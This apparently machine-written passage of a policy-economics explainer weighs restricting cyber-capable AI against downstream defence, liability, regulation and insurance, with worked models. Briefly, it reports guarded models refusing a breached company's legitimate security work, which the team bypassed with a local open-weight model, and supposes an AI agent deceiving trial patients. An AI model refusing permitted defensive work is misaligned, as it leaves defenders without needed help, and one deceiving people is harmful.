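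Anthropic's release policy has also changed quickly. In early June it said that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. By late August it had made Claude Fable 5 broadly available while blocking cyber work that could serve either attack or defence. Since October, vetted security teams have been able to apply for three levels of access with progressively fewer safeguards. In a test reported by The Hacker News, the safeguards on another model, Claude Opus 5.5, blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users and 46 for teams with the lowest level of special access. Teams at the next level met no blocks and completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. The buffer for the public now depends on how well these filters and customer checks work and on how fast competitors catch up.

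The value of the delay is much less certain than its length. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. If each exploited flaw costs its victims $1 million, 1,550 repairs would save $1.55 billion if attackers would otherwise exploit every flaw, but only about $7 million if they would exploit two in every 442. The rate of exploitation might be low because most of the flaws are of little use to attackers, or because secrecy and patches have worked so far. In the second case, the low rate would be little evidence of what would happen after an unrestricted release. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what attackers with a comparable model did to software that nobody had repaired.

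Repair rates also vary widely between organisations. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic says was largely because they were working on their own code. Volunteers repairing shared code were much slower, but delaying a model's release gives everyone the same amount of time to make repairs.

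Suppose companies and volunteers each have 5,000 flaws to repair, and companies repair 1,500 a month while volunteers repair 100. If each flaw repaired before release is worth $1 million, a month of delay is worth $1.6 billion at first. After a little over three months the companies have finished, and a further month is worth only $0.1 billion. If a month of delay costs more than that, it is better to release the model at that point and accept the risk to the volunteers' software, unless somebody can speed up their repairs. In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for its models to organisations that help secure open-source software. Such help justifies a longer delay if it speeds up the volunteers' repairs enough, but credits will do little if too few people have time to review the patches.

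## When defenders need the restricted capability

Restrictions on AI also affect people who would use it for defence. An AI system that finds flaws in hospital software is useful to both criminals and the hospital. If a restriction denies the system to both, the hospital finds flaws more slowly and at greater expense. The basic economic model leaves out this effect because its price of defence stays the same however tight the restriction is.

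### The extra cost term

Let the price of a unit of defence, b(r), depend on the level of restriction. Society then wants the lowest value of

total cost = a·r + b(r)·d + p(r)·L(d)

and the condition for the best level of restriction becomes

−p′(r)·L(d) = a + b′(r)·d

b′(r) is the change in the price of defence per unit of extra restriction, so the new term, b′(r)·d, is the amount that unit adds to society's total cost of defence. It is positive if a broad limit takes tools away from defenders. The price *a* must then exclude the defenders' losses, because the new term already counts them.

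Cheaper defence now weakens the case for restriction in a second way, because a restriction that raises the price of defence costs more when society is buying more of it. The cross-effect, which was p′L′ in the basic model, becomes

p′(r)·L′(d) + b′(r)

If b′ is positive, restriction and defence are stronger substitutes. If b′ is negative, restriction makes defence cheaper, and the two are complements when this effect outweighs p′L′.

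In the earlier worked example, both measures cost 1 per unit and expected harm was 100/((1+r)(1+d)). Suppose each unit of restriction now adds c to the price of a unit of defence.

| c | Best restriction | Best defence | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | 3.64 | 11.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 16.3 |
| 1 | Any mix where (1+r)(1+d) = 10 | | 19 |
| 2 | 9 or 0 | 0 or 9 | 19 |

When c is above 1, society does best to use only restriction or only defence, and a small change in price can switch which one is better. For example, when c is 2 and defence starts at a price of 1.1, the best plan is 9 units of restriction and no defence. If the starting price is 0.9 instead, the best plan is 9.5 units of defence and no restriction.

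The measures would become complements at the original mix only if each unit of restriction cut the price of defence by more than 0.22. That might happen if withholding a model spares open-source maintainers a large number of poor bug reports.

### Narayanan and Kapoor against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that nonproliferation makes society less resilient.

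1. A model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful. When somebody asks for a persuasive email, the model doesn't know whether the sender is a marketer or a phisher. Limits on the model therefore block good uses or fail to stop bad ones.
2. Determined attackers will get the capability anyway. The methods are widely known, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore licensing rules.
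3. Defenders benefit from the same capability, often more than attackers do, because they can search their own systems and repair the flaws before anyone exploits them.
4. Limits therefore take tools from defenders while motivated attackers build their own.
5. Concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure. Many products come to depend on one model and share its flaws, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Windows.

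Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong downstream, in email filters, browser protections and checks on people who order biological materials.

In the economic model's terms, they claim that p′ is close to zero, because attackers get the capability regardless, and that b′ is positive. If both are true, restriction does harm and has no benefit. But the first claim weakens the second. If anyone can get a comparable AI model within months, defenders can get it too, unless they obey rules that attackers ignore. Defenders then lose only the difference in capability between the restricted model and the best one they can lawfully use.

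Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026, puts that gap at a few months. It also offers fuzzers as a precedent. These programs bombard software with unusual inputs until it fails, and for years they have found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became core defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

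Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. This position is fairly close to Toner's idea of adaptation buffers. But they still object that a government determined to prevent access, rather than just delay it, would have to keep adding controls, first on open-weight models and then on customers of the closed ones.

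They also warn that a society relying on nonproliferation will suffer more when it fails. In the worked example, with c back at zero, the best mix of defence and restriction leaves expected harm of $4.6 million. If the restriction collapses before society can buy more defence, harm rises to $21.5 million. Buying 9 units of defence and no restriction would leave harm at $10 million either way, but the total cost would be $19 million, against $11.9 million for the mix while the restriction holds. Defence alone is the cheaper of the two plans only if the chance of collapse is above 42%.

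### The case for limiting access

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would let a technology with both civilian and military uses spread widely if it favours defenders. They would limit it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, they treat the case as open to debate.

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI favours attackers in biology and in critical infrastructure. A cure takes much longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread, and many viruses still have no cure. Power and water companies often leave software unpatched for years, because they can't interrupt the service, the supplier has closed, or other equipment needs the old version. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the company has missed. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is in a better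 position.

How much a limit hurts defenders depends mainly on what they can do with the capability. A water company that can't install patches loses little when a limit takes away an AI model that writes them. In the economic model, d is small in this case, so the extra cost b′(r)·d is small too.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced chips, protecting the parameters of the most capable models from theft, and building safeguards into the models that the public can use. They want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small rogue states. They consider it implausible to keep AI secrets from a superpower, so their plan doesn't fail just because rich countries can train their own models. Falling training costs are a more serious problem for the plan.

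The two sides disagree more about biology than about software. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting the tools that find software flaws, as long as those tools continue to favour defenders. In biology, they expect existing controls on dangerous materials and equipment to work against terrorists who use AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want to ban the release of the parameters of any model that matches an expert virologist. The ban seems the better policy if even a few attackers could get past the controls on materials, because defence can't undo most of the harm from a pandemic.

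### Vetted access

Hendrycks and colleagues would also let legitimate researchers, such as virologists, use the restricted capabilities after the developer has verified who they are. If vetting works, b′ is close to zero and much of the objection to restriction disappears.

In the race between attacker and defender, the outcome depends heavily on which of them a limit slows. As before, the table uses m for the defender's discovery rate and t for the attacker's incentive, and the repair rate stays at 1.

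| Whom the limit slows | m | t | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no limit) | 2 | 4 | $11.7m |
| Attackers and defenders equally | 1 | 2 | $11.7m |
| Attackers, and defenders half as much | 1.5 | 2 | $5.4m |
| Attackers only | 2 | 2 | $0 |
| Defenders, and attackers only slightly | 1 | 3.6 | $18.9m |

Vetting that halves defenders' loss gives slightly more than half the benefit of perfect vetting. The last row shows the situation Narayanan and Kapoor fear, in which attackers switch to an open-weight model that is almost as good and defenders lose the model they relied on.

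The policy institute IAPS calls the selective approach "differential access". Its *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends making lower-risk capabilities widely available, managing who gets medium-risk ones, and restricting the most dangerous ones to select defenders. Developers have already tried versions of this in their defender-first releases (see "Restriction that buys time for defence").

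Vetting tends to give access to the defenders who need help least. The R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* complains that vetting schemes have favoured large and well-known companies. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* supports the approach but acknowledges that many critical defenders lack the expertise and money to use these models well. But admitting more users also carries risks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* argues against giving unreleased models to the whole US government at first, partly because wider access would expose them to theft.

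The timing of access also matters. During the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, guarded models refused to help its security team because the attacker's code looked dangerous. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, an account by an IT services company, describes how the team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished days of work in hours. Approval arranged in advance might have prevented the refusals, but a week-long check would have been too slow to help. Strict nonproliferation would forbid the release of open-weight models like the one the team used.

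Vetting can't help if developers remove the capability altogether, because even trustworthy defenders then can't get it from them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports experts' fears that companies will remove the capability if they expect to be punished for building models that can identify flaws.

### What happens as both sides invest more

AI can make both attackers and defenders more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both increase their efforts, attackers often gain at first and defenders gain later.

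In their model of software flaws, a system has N flaws that nobody has found. One unit of effort finds one flaw, and the two sides search independently. If the attacker makes effort A and the defender makes effort D, neither above N, the attacker can expect to end up with

A × (N − D)/N

flaws that the defender has missed. With 10 flaws and equal effort, the attacker expects 1.6 usable flaws when each side's effort is 2, 2.5 when it is 5, 1.6 when it is 8, and none when it is 10. At low effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws. At high effort, the defender has found nearly everything, so the attacker has little left to use.

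A broad limit that cuts both sides' effort can therefore help or harm. Cutting effort from 5 to 2 lowers the number of usable flaws from 2.5 to 1.6, but cutting it from 8 to 5 raises the number from 1.6 to 2.5. A limit on attackers alone lowers the number of usable flaws unless the defender has already found every flaw.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern. First, the defender wins at any point it covers fully. Second, with enough investment, the defender can cover every point. Third, below that level of investment, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit. Fourth, the attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at some point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors can miss and they interfere with one another when there are many of them. If each interceptor works 80% of the time and the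 two sides fire equal numbers, then on average 2 missiles get through when each side fires 10, and 20 get through when each side fires 100.

When patching is slow, full coverage no longer guarantees that the defender wins, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it. Suppose the defender repairs only a share f of the flaws it finds. If both sides make equal effort x, the expected number of unrepaired flaws the attacker finds is x(1 − f·x/10), which peaks at an effort of 5/f. If f is a half or less, this number keeps rising until both sides have found all 10 flaws. In that case, better tools for everyone favour attackers at every level of effort, and a broad limit on both sides reduces harm.

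This extension helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor can be right about browsers while Hendrycks and colleagues are right about water plants. It also suggests that faster repair could make a useful broad limit harmful. Under Project Glasswing, software makers have patched well under half of the flaws found, though many repairs are still under way.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also consider what happens if automated tools tend to find the same flaws. That favours defenders, because the attacker is then less likely to find a flaw the defender has missed. But defenders keep this advantage only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

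### How widely should a firm deploy AI?

Organisations can also restrict AI themselves, by giving it fewer tasks. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. The AI has capability θ, and the firm's readiness to use it productively is μ. The loss factor, λ, measures how much damage a breach does, and is lower when the firm contains breaches well, for example by keeping its systems separate. Profit is

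(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]·λαθ − d

The first two terms are the value of the AI's work minus the cost of reorganising the business around it. The fraction in square brackets is the probability of a breach, and λαθ is the loss if one happens.

For any level of deployment, the firm spends on security until another dollar saves one dollar of expected loss:

λθα²/(α + d)² = 1, so d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

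This holds when λθ is above 1. Otherwise, the firm spends nothing on security. At the best level of security, the expected loss is α√(λθ), and security spending plus expected loss comes to α(2√(λθ) − 1). Subtracting this from the value of the AI's work leaves a profit of

(θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2

which is highest at

best deployment = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

The best level of deployment equals capability (θ) plus readiness plus 1, minus twice the square root of the product of the loss factor (λ) and capability. Higher capability therefore reduces deployment whenever λ is above 1 and θ is below λ, which Choi calls the deployment paradox. The table applies his formulas with readiness set to 4.

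| Loss factor | Capability | Best deployment | Security spending | Expected breach loss | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.01 | 3.37 | 6.38 | 4.52 |

With a loss factor of 4, the firm responds to the better AI by cutting deployment from 2 to 1.25. If it could choose, it would keep the old system and upgrade only once capability passed 9. Halving the loss factor raises deployment to about 3, so the firm restricts its own deployment less when harm is better contained.

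The firm deploys so much more that expected breach losses rise by 70%. In the basic model, cheaper defence also loosened restriction, but harm still fell. Here the firm accepts more harm because the extra deployment is worth more to it than the added losses. This is good for society only if the firm bears the losses itself. If customers and other outsiders lose as much as the firm, the socially best deployment is 1.25, not 3.01. A regulator who could cap deployment but couldn't make the firm spend more on security would set the cap lower still, at about 0.89 (see "Liability after harm and safety rules before it").

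The paradox depends on the assumption that firms give more capable systems more authority, meaning wider access to data and more power to act without approval. That is why θ appears in the loss from a breach. If authority stayed at its first-row level while capability rose to 2.25, the best level of deployment would rise from 2 to 3.25, even with the loss factor still at 4.

Choi has only indirect evidence for the assumption that firms grant more authority to better models, and he acknowledges that no dataset measures this. He cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. Still, a hospital that wants an AI agent to patch its software must give the agent permission to change the systems it protects. If the hospital can confine that permission to one system at a time, it can use a better model without risking all of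 them at once.

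## Liability after harm and safety rules before it

In the basic model, a single decision-maker chooses both restriction and defence. In practice, developers decide how to test an AI model and who can use it, users decide which tasks to give it, and victims decide how well to protect themselves. Each considers mainly its own costs, so together they are unlikely to reach the best mix of restriction and defence unless something makes them count the costs that fall on others. The two main ways governments can do this are liability, which makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards, and safety regulation, which requires a minimum level of care beforehand.

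### How liability makes a developer count the harm

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer sells an AI agent to manage a hospital group's records. The agent has a 10% chance of destroying them, which would cost the group $40 million. More testing would cost the developer $1 million and halve that chance, reducing the group's expected loss by $2 million. If the developer bears none of the loss, it gains nothing from the tests and skips them. Under strict liability, it must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The tests then reduce its expected payout by $2 million, more than they cost, so it runs them.

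Liability doesn't give the developer enough reason to run the tests if it can't pay for the harm. If it has only $15 million, that is the most it can lose, and the tests save it $0.75 million. The same problem arises if the hospitals may never sue. If there is a 40% chance that they trace the fault and win, the tests save the developer $0.8 million. In both cases the developer skips the tests, although their benefit to society is still twice their cost. A regulator could require the tests, but it would have to know that they were worthwhile.

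### When to use liability, regulation or both

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, weighs these weaknesses against each other. A party spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants the lowest value of x + p(x)·h. If q is the chance of a suit and y is the party's assets, a party facing strict liability minimises

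x + p(x)·q·(h or y, whichever is smaller)

Each party knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across parties, so it has to set the same minimum level of care for everyone. That minimum is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous ones. If suits are uncertain, liability leads everyone to take too little care. More dangerous parties still take more care than safer ones, until the harm exceeds their assets.

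Shavell concludes that liability alone is best if everyone who causes harm is certain to be sued and can pay in full, and that regulation alone is best if suits are unlikely enough or injurers' assets are small enough. In between, society should use both, usually with a lower minimum safety standard than it would set without liability.

In his numerical example, harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. His figures imply that p(x) is e^(−x/10), so every extra $7 of care roughly halves the chance of an accident. The ideal level of care runs from $69 for the safest party to $92 for the most dangerous. With no liability, the best minimum level of care is $86.12, the ideal level for a party that would cause the average harm of $55,000.

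| Assets | Chance of suit | Best minimum alongside liability | Parties that the minimum affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those who would cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | Everyone |

In the last row, liability never leads anyone to spend more than $80, so it adds nothing to the regulation.

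Liability and regulation are strong substitutes here, even where it is best to use both. Without either, nobody takes any care and the average party causes $55,000 of harm. The best regulatory minimum alone cuts the total cost of care and harm to about $96. But if liability is already in place, with the assets and chance of suit in the second row, adding the best minimum saves only about 13 cents.

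Regulation is more useful when the government knows something about the danger that the parties don't. In an extension of the example, only the regulator knows whether every accident will do an extra $0, $10,000 or $20,000 of harm. With the assets and chance of suit in the first row, the best minimum alongside liability is $0, $70 or $81, respectively. AI developers probably know their own models better than any regulator does, but a government may know more about which terrorists are looking for a weapon.

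*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) adds administrative costs to the comparison. Liability incurs court costs only after an accident, whereas regulation requires paying inspectors even if nothing goes wrong. That favours liability for familiar, traceable accidents, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's garage. For nuclear accidents or widespread exposure to a carcinogen, injurers' inability to pay and the difficulty of tracing the cause favour regulation. The worst AI harms seem closer to the second group.

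The weakest assumption in Shavell's model is that courts don't raise damages to make up for injurers who are never sued. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, lets courts do this, so if only half of injurers are sued, damages double. With this correction, and if all parties have the same assets, using both liability and regulation is never better than using the best one alone. Joint use can help if assets vary, because regulation then controls the poor parties while liability controls the rich ones. This version of the argument fits AI developers well, since they range from start-ups to some of the world's largest companies. But Schmitz also points out that if the regulatory minimum could depend on a party's wealth, each party would need only one of the two tools.

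### Uncertainty about what the court will demand

Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, ask what happens when firms can't predict that standard. The firms in their model can always pay and always face a suit, so Shavell's reasons for regulation don't apply.

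Extra care benefits such a firm in two ways. It reduces expected harm, though the firm counts this only when it would be liable. It also reduces the chance that the court finds the firm negligent, which is valuable to the firm but not in itself to society. If the court's standard is fairly predictable, a little more care greatly reduces that chance, so the firm takes too much care. If the standard is very unpredictable, a little more care hardly changes the chance, and the firm takes too little.

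We can apply this to the party in Shavell's example that would cause $55,000 of harm and should spend $86 on care. If it thinks the court's standard is equally likely to be anywhere within $5 of $86, it spends $88. If the range is $30 either side, it spends $83. At $10 either side, the two errors cancel out and it spends $86.

Regulation helps only the firm that would otherwise take too little care. Kolstad and colleagues assume that courts never demand less than the regulatory minimum, so a minimum rules out the most lenient standards and makes the firm expect a stricter court. In the example with the $30 range, a minimum of $76 raises the firm's spending to the ideal $86, while a minimum of $86 would raise it too far, to $88. They conclude that regulators should set the minimum below the ideal level of care whenever the court's standard is uncertain in this way.

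Kolstad and colleagues call liability and regulation complementary because using both can be better than using liability alone. But in the example, liability lowers the best minimum from $86 to $76, so the two are closer to substitutes in the sense used for access limits and backups. Schmitz makes the more basic objection that the regulator in this model knows the ideal level of care and could simply require it, so the model can't explain why society needs liability at all. To explain that, the model would need a regulator more like Shavell's, who can't tell safe firms from dangerous ones.

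The result about uncertainty is still useful for AI because courts have few precedents on how carefully a developer should test an agent. They had similarly few on genetic engineering, the example Kolstad and colleagues use. The case for a regulatory minimum should weaken as precedents accumulate.

### Victims who can protect themselves

Potential victims control most downstream defence, and liability affects how much of it they buy. Kolstad and colleagues leave out this effect by assuming that victims already take the right amount of care.

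Guido Calabresi, whose *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) is a founding work in the economics of liability, argued for placing a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose the hospital group could buy backups for $0.8 million that would reduce its loss from $40 million to $15 million. Total expected costs, including the harm, are then:

| Measures | Total expected cost |
|---|---|
| Neither | $4m |
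| Developer's tests | $3m |
| Hospitals' backups | $2.3m |
| Both | $2.55m |

The hospitals can avoid the loss most cheaply. But if the developer must compensate them in full, they have no financial reason to buy backups. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. The developer runs its tests, and the total cost is $3 million. With no liability, the hospitals would buy the backups and the total cost would be $2.3 million.

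A court could fix this by limiting the award to $15 million, the loss that a group with backups would have suffered. The hospitals would buy backups to avoid bearing the other $25 million. The developer would skip the tests, which would now save it only $0.75 million. As in the basic model, cheap defence would reduce upstream care, without anyone planning the mix. If the backups cost $3 million instead, the hospitals wouldn't buy them and the developer would run its tests, which is again the cheapest outcome. The court needs to know only how much the backups would have saved and whether they were worth buying.

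Compensation for death or serious injury is never full. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that negligence liability alone can work badly in such cases if victims can change their exposure to the danger, and that the best policy may combine negligence liability with regulation.

Victims' defences also affect one another. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied this as "interdependent security". In a standard example, an airline screens its own bags but also carries bags transferred from an airline that doesn't. Suppose two hospitals share a network. An unprotected hospital has a 20% chance of a direct break-in that costs it $1 million, and a 10% chance of passing an intruder on to its neighbour. Protection costs $190,000 and stops direct break-ins, but not intruders from the neighbour. Each hospital can suffer the loss only once.

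Protection costs each hospital $190,000. It saves a hospital $200,000 if the neighbouring hospital is also protected, but only $180,000 if the neighbour is not, because an intruder may still get in through the neighbour. The two hospitals' defences are complements, so each will buy protection only if the other does. Both can end up unprotected, at an expected cost of $280,000 each, although both would be better off paying the $190,000. If a rule requires one hospital to buy protection, the other will choose to buy it too. Liability for passing on an intruder would also work, if investigators could trace the intruder's route.

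This model's weakest assumption is that the risk of attack is fixed. When attackers choose their targets, protecting one hospital can instead increase the risk to its neighbour, as trackers on some cars in Mexico did for cars without them.

### Liability law for AI in 2026

The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive, which makes producers strictly liable for defective products. The new version covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A separate AI Liability Directive, intended to help claimants in other cases, never became law. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees both directives as recognition that people harmed by AI have trouble proving their claims, because the systems are opaque and several companies contribute to each product. One remedy is a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes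 the system was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

Responsibility is hardest to settle across borders. In Tran's example, a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model, and the chatbot gives harmful advice. The local company is the clearer defendant, while the American developer's responsibility remains unsettled.

In the United States, general liability law already applies to AI. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, identify four relevant parts of it:

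- Negligence requires reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injury.
- Products liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products.
- The rule on abnormally dangerous activities imposes strict liability for unusual activities that stay very risky even when people take reasonable care.
- Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit at work, and courts could extend this to AI agents.

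Someone who deliberately misuses an AI system is liable for the harm. But a terrorist group is unlikely to have assets within a court's reach, so the threat of a lawsuit probably won't deter it. Weil and colleagues therefore ask whether the developer should pay as well.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants developers of advanced AI to face strict liability, much like people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite. Strict liability doesn't solve the problem of harms too large for anyone to pay for. Writing in Noema, he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The claims would bankrupt its developer, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the toll might be even higher.

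His solution is to collect for the catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Suppose an AI agent running a drug trial deceives patients into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The same tendency to deceive might, in another setting, have led to a disaster. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out his formula for a claimant's punitive award:

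award = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm for which no court could collect damages, estimated from what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. C_P is the claimant's own compensation, and C_T is the total compensation the developer could expect to owe. E_P measures how much precautions against the claimant's type of injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

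Suppose N is $500 million, the developer expected to owe $10 million, and a patient receives $1 million of that. Her punitive award is $50 million if her injury has an average link to the catastrophe, and $100 million if the link is twice as strong. A precaution that prevents some injuries without reducing N doesn't lower the punitive damages a developer expects to pay, so developers have a reason to reduce the catastrophic risk itself.

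The formula works only if C_T is an expected total. Weil suggests that courts could estimate it from the harm the system actually did, but the developer would then pay too little. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a near miss. If the court uses actual harm, the developer pays N in total when a near miss happens, so it expects to pay a tenth of N. If the court uses expected harm, the developer pays ten times N when a near miss happens, so it expects to pay N.

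Bills of that size may again be more than a developer can pay. In Weil's example, an AI system has a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, the figure Jones uses for Americans, N is $80 billion. With a 10% chance of a near miss, the punitive bill would be $800 billion, which would bankrupt almost any developer. In a talk at Harvard College (2026), Weil combined punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities (see "Insurance for AI harms").

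The proposal's weakest assumption is that a smaller accident will precede a catastrophe. Weil acknowledges, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability works poorly against a catastrophe when such an accident is unlikely. Developers could also avoid lawsuits by preventing small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and replies that courts should give heavy weight to the link between injury and catastrophe, but this has no effect if there are no injuries to sue over.

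In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives, arguing that liability directly addresses the central policy problem. Shavell's model supports him for harms that developers can pay for, but it supports regulation for uninsurable catastrophes.

### Adopting a dangerous technology slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might prove disastrous. If the disaster comes, each sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to its capabilities, and some sectors can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. A sector should adopt the technology when

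gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × value of what it would then lose

In their illustration, the new technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because it makes the eventual damage larger, while a short delay gives up little compared with the gains still to come.

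Firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. In a second illustration, a firm whose technology would cause damage worth four times its output takes into account damage worth only twice its output. The figures below are for year 30, calculated from the published formula.

| Case | Share of sectors using the technology in year 30 |
|---|---|
| Best for society, 2.6% growth | 29% |
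| What firms choose, 2.6% growth | 92% |
| Best for society, 3.8% growth | 14% |
| Best for society, 2.6% growth, only a quarter of sectors unable to switch back | 73% |

In the last row, the ability to switch back counts as downstream defence. Better defence justifies much faster adoption, so restriction and defence are substitutes in this case.

A tax on using the technology could correct the firms' choices if it matched the damage they ignore. For a sector whose damage is four times its output, the formula gives a tax of 71% of output at the start and 19% by year 30. The government would need a different rate for each sector. A single rate would delay every sector but couldn't change the order in which they adopt, and the most dangerous sectors may be the ones whose firms bear the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is to let low-damage sectors choose freely and ban the technology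 in the others until a set date. They prove that some such ban is better than no policy, and find that combining it with a tax is better still.

Their weakest assumption is that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would be a reason to try it in a few sectors, or might increase the risk, which would be a reason to wait.

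### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

Taxes and liability also fail if developers think the danger is smaller than it is. Suppose a regulator believes a new AI product has a 5% chance of doing $1 billion of harm, an expected harm of $50 million. The product would earn its developer $30 million, which is also its whole value to society. If the developer puts the chance at 1%, it expects to pay only $10 million in damages and releases the product. The regulator could demand five times the damages. But another developer that put the chance at 5% would then expect to pay $250 million, and might withhold a product worth $100 million. The regulator can't set the right charge without knowing what each developer believes.

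In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles first proposed combining safety rules with liability. They found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough by itself. But if tests are cheap, mandatory testing together with liability comes close to the best outcome, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

In their 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues focus on the disagreement about risk and propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether the developer can release the product immediately or must test it in a sandbox, a limited trial under supervision. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. In their model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society because the decision no longer depends on what the developer believes.

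The policy relies on informative trials. If a product has a one in a thousand chance of seriously harming each user, a trial with 100 people would show no serious harm about 90% of the time. Among a million users, the same risk would seriously harm about 1,000. A larger trial would reveal more but would also expose more people, and it could still miss dangers that appear only in ordinary use.

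## Insurance for AI harms

Market insurance changes who bears a loss, but not its probability or size unless the buyer behaves differently once insured. Ehrlich and Becker (1972) worked out when buyers would take more care and when less. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) restates their results: market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, while market insurance and self-protection can be complements. The second result is surprising because one would expect insured people to take fewer precautions.

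### Prevention with and without an insurer

The person with wealth of 100 and a 50% chance of losing 90 refused to pay 5 for protection that would cut the chance to 44%. If an insurer offers her full cover at a fair premium, equal to its expected payout, she pays 45 without the protection and keeps 55 whether or not the loss occurs. If the insurer can see that she has bought the protection, the premium falls to 39.6. Spending 5 on protection then saves her 5.4, so she buys it. She had refused because the protection might fail, and the insurer now bears that risk.

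If the insurer can't see whether she has bought the protection, the premium is the same either way, so she again refuses to buy it, a problem known as moral hazard. The insurer expects this and charges 45, so she ends up with 55 instead of 55.4.

The table adds the self-insurance from the earlier example, which costs 5 and cuts the loss from 90 to 79. Each figure is the guaranteed sum she would value as much as the corresponding arrangement.

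| | No insurance | Full insurance, insurer sees her care | Full insurance, insurer can't see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 31.6 | 55 | 55 |
| Protection | 26.0 | 55.4 | 50 |
| Self-insurance | 39.0 | 55.5 | 55.5 |

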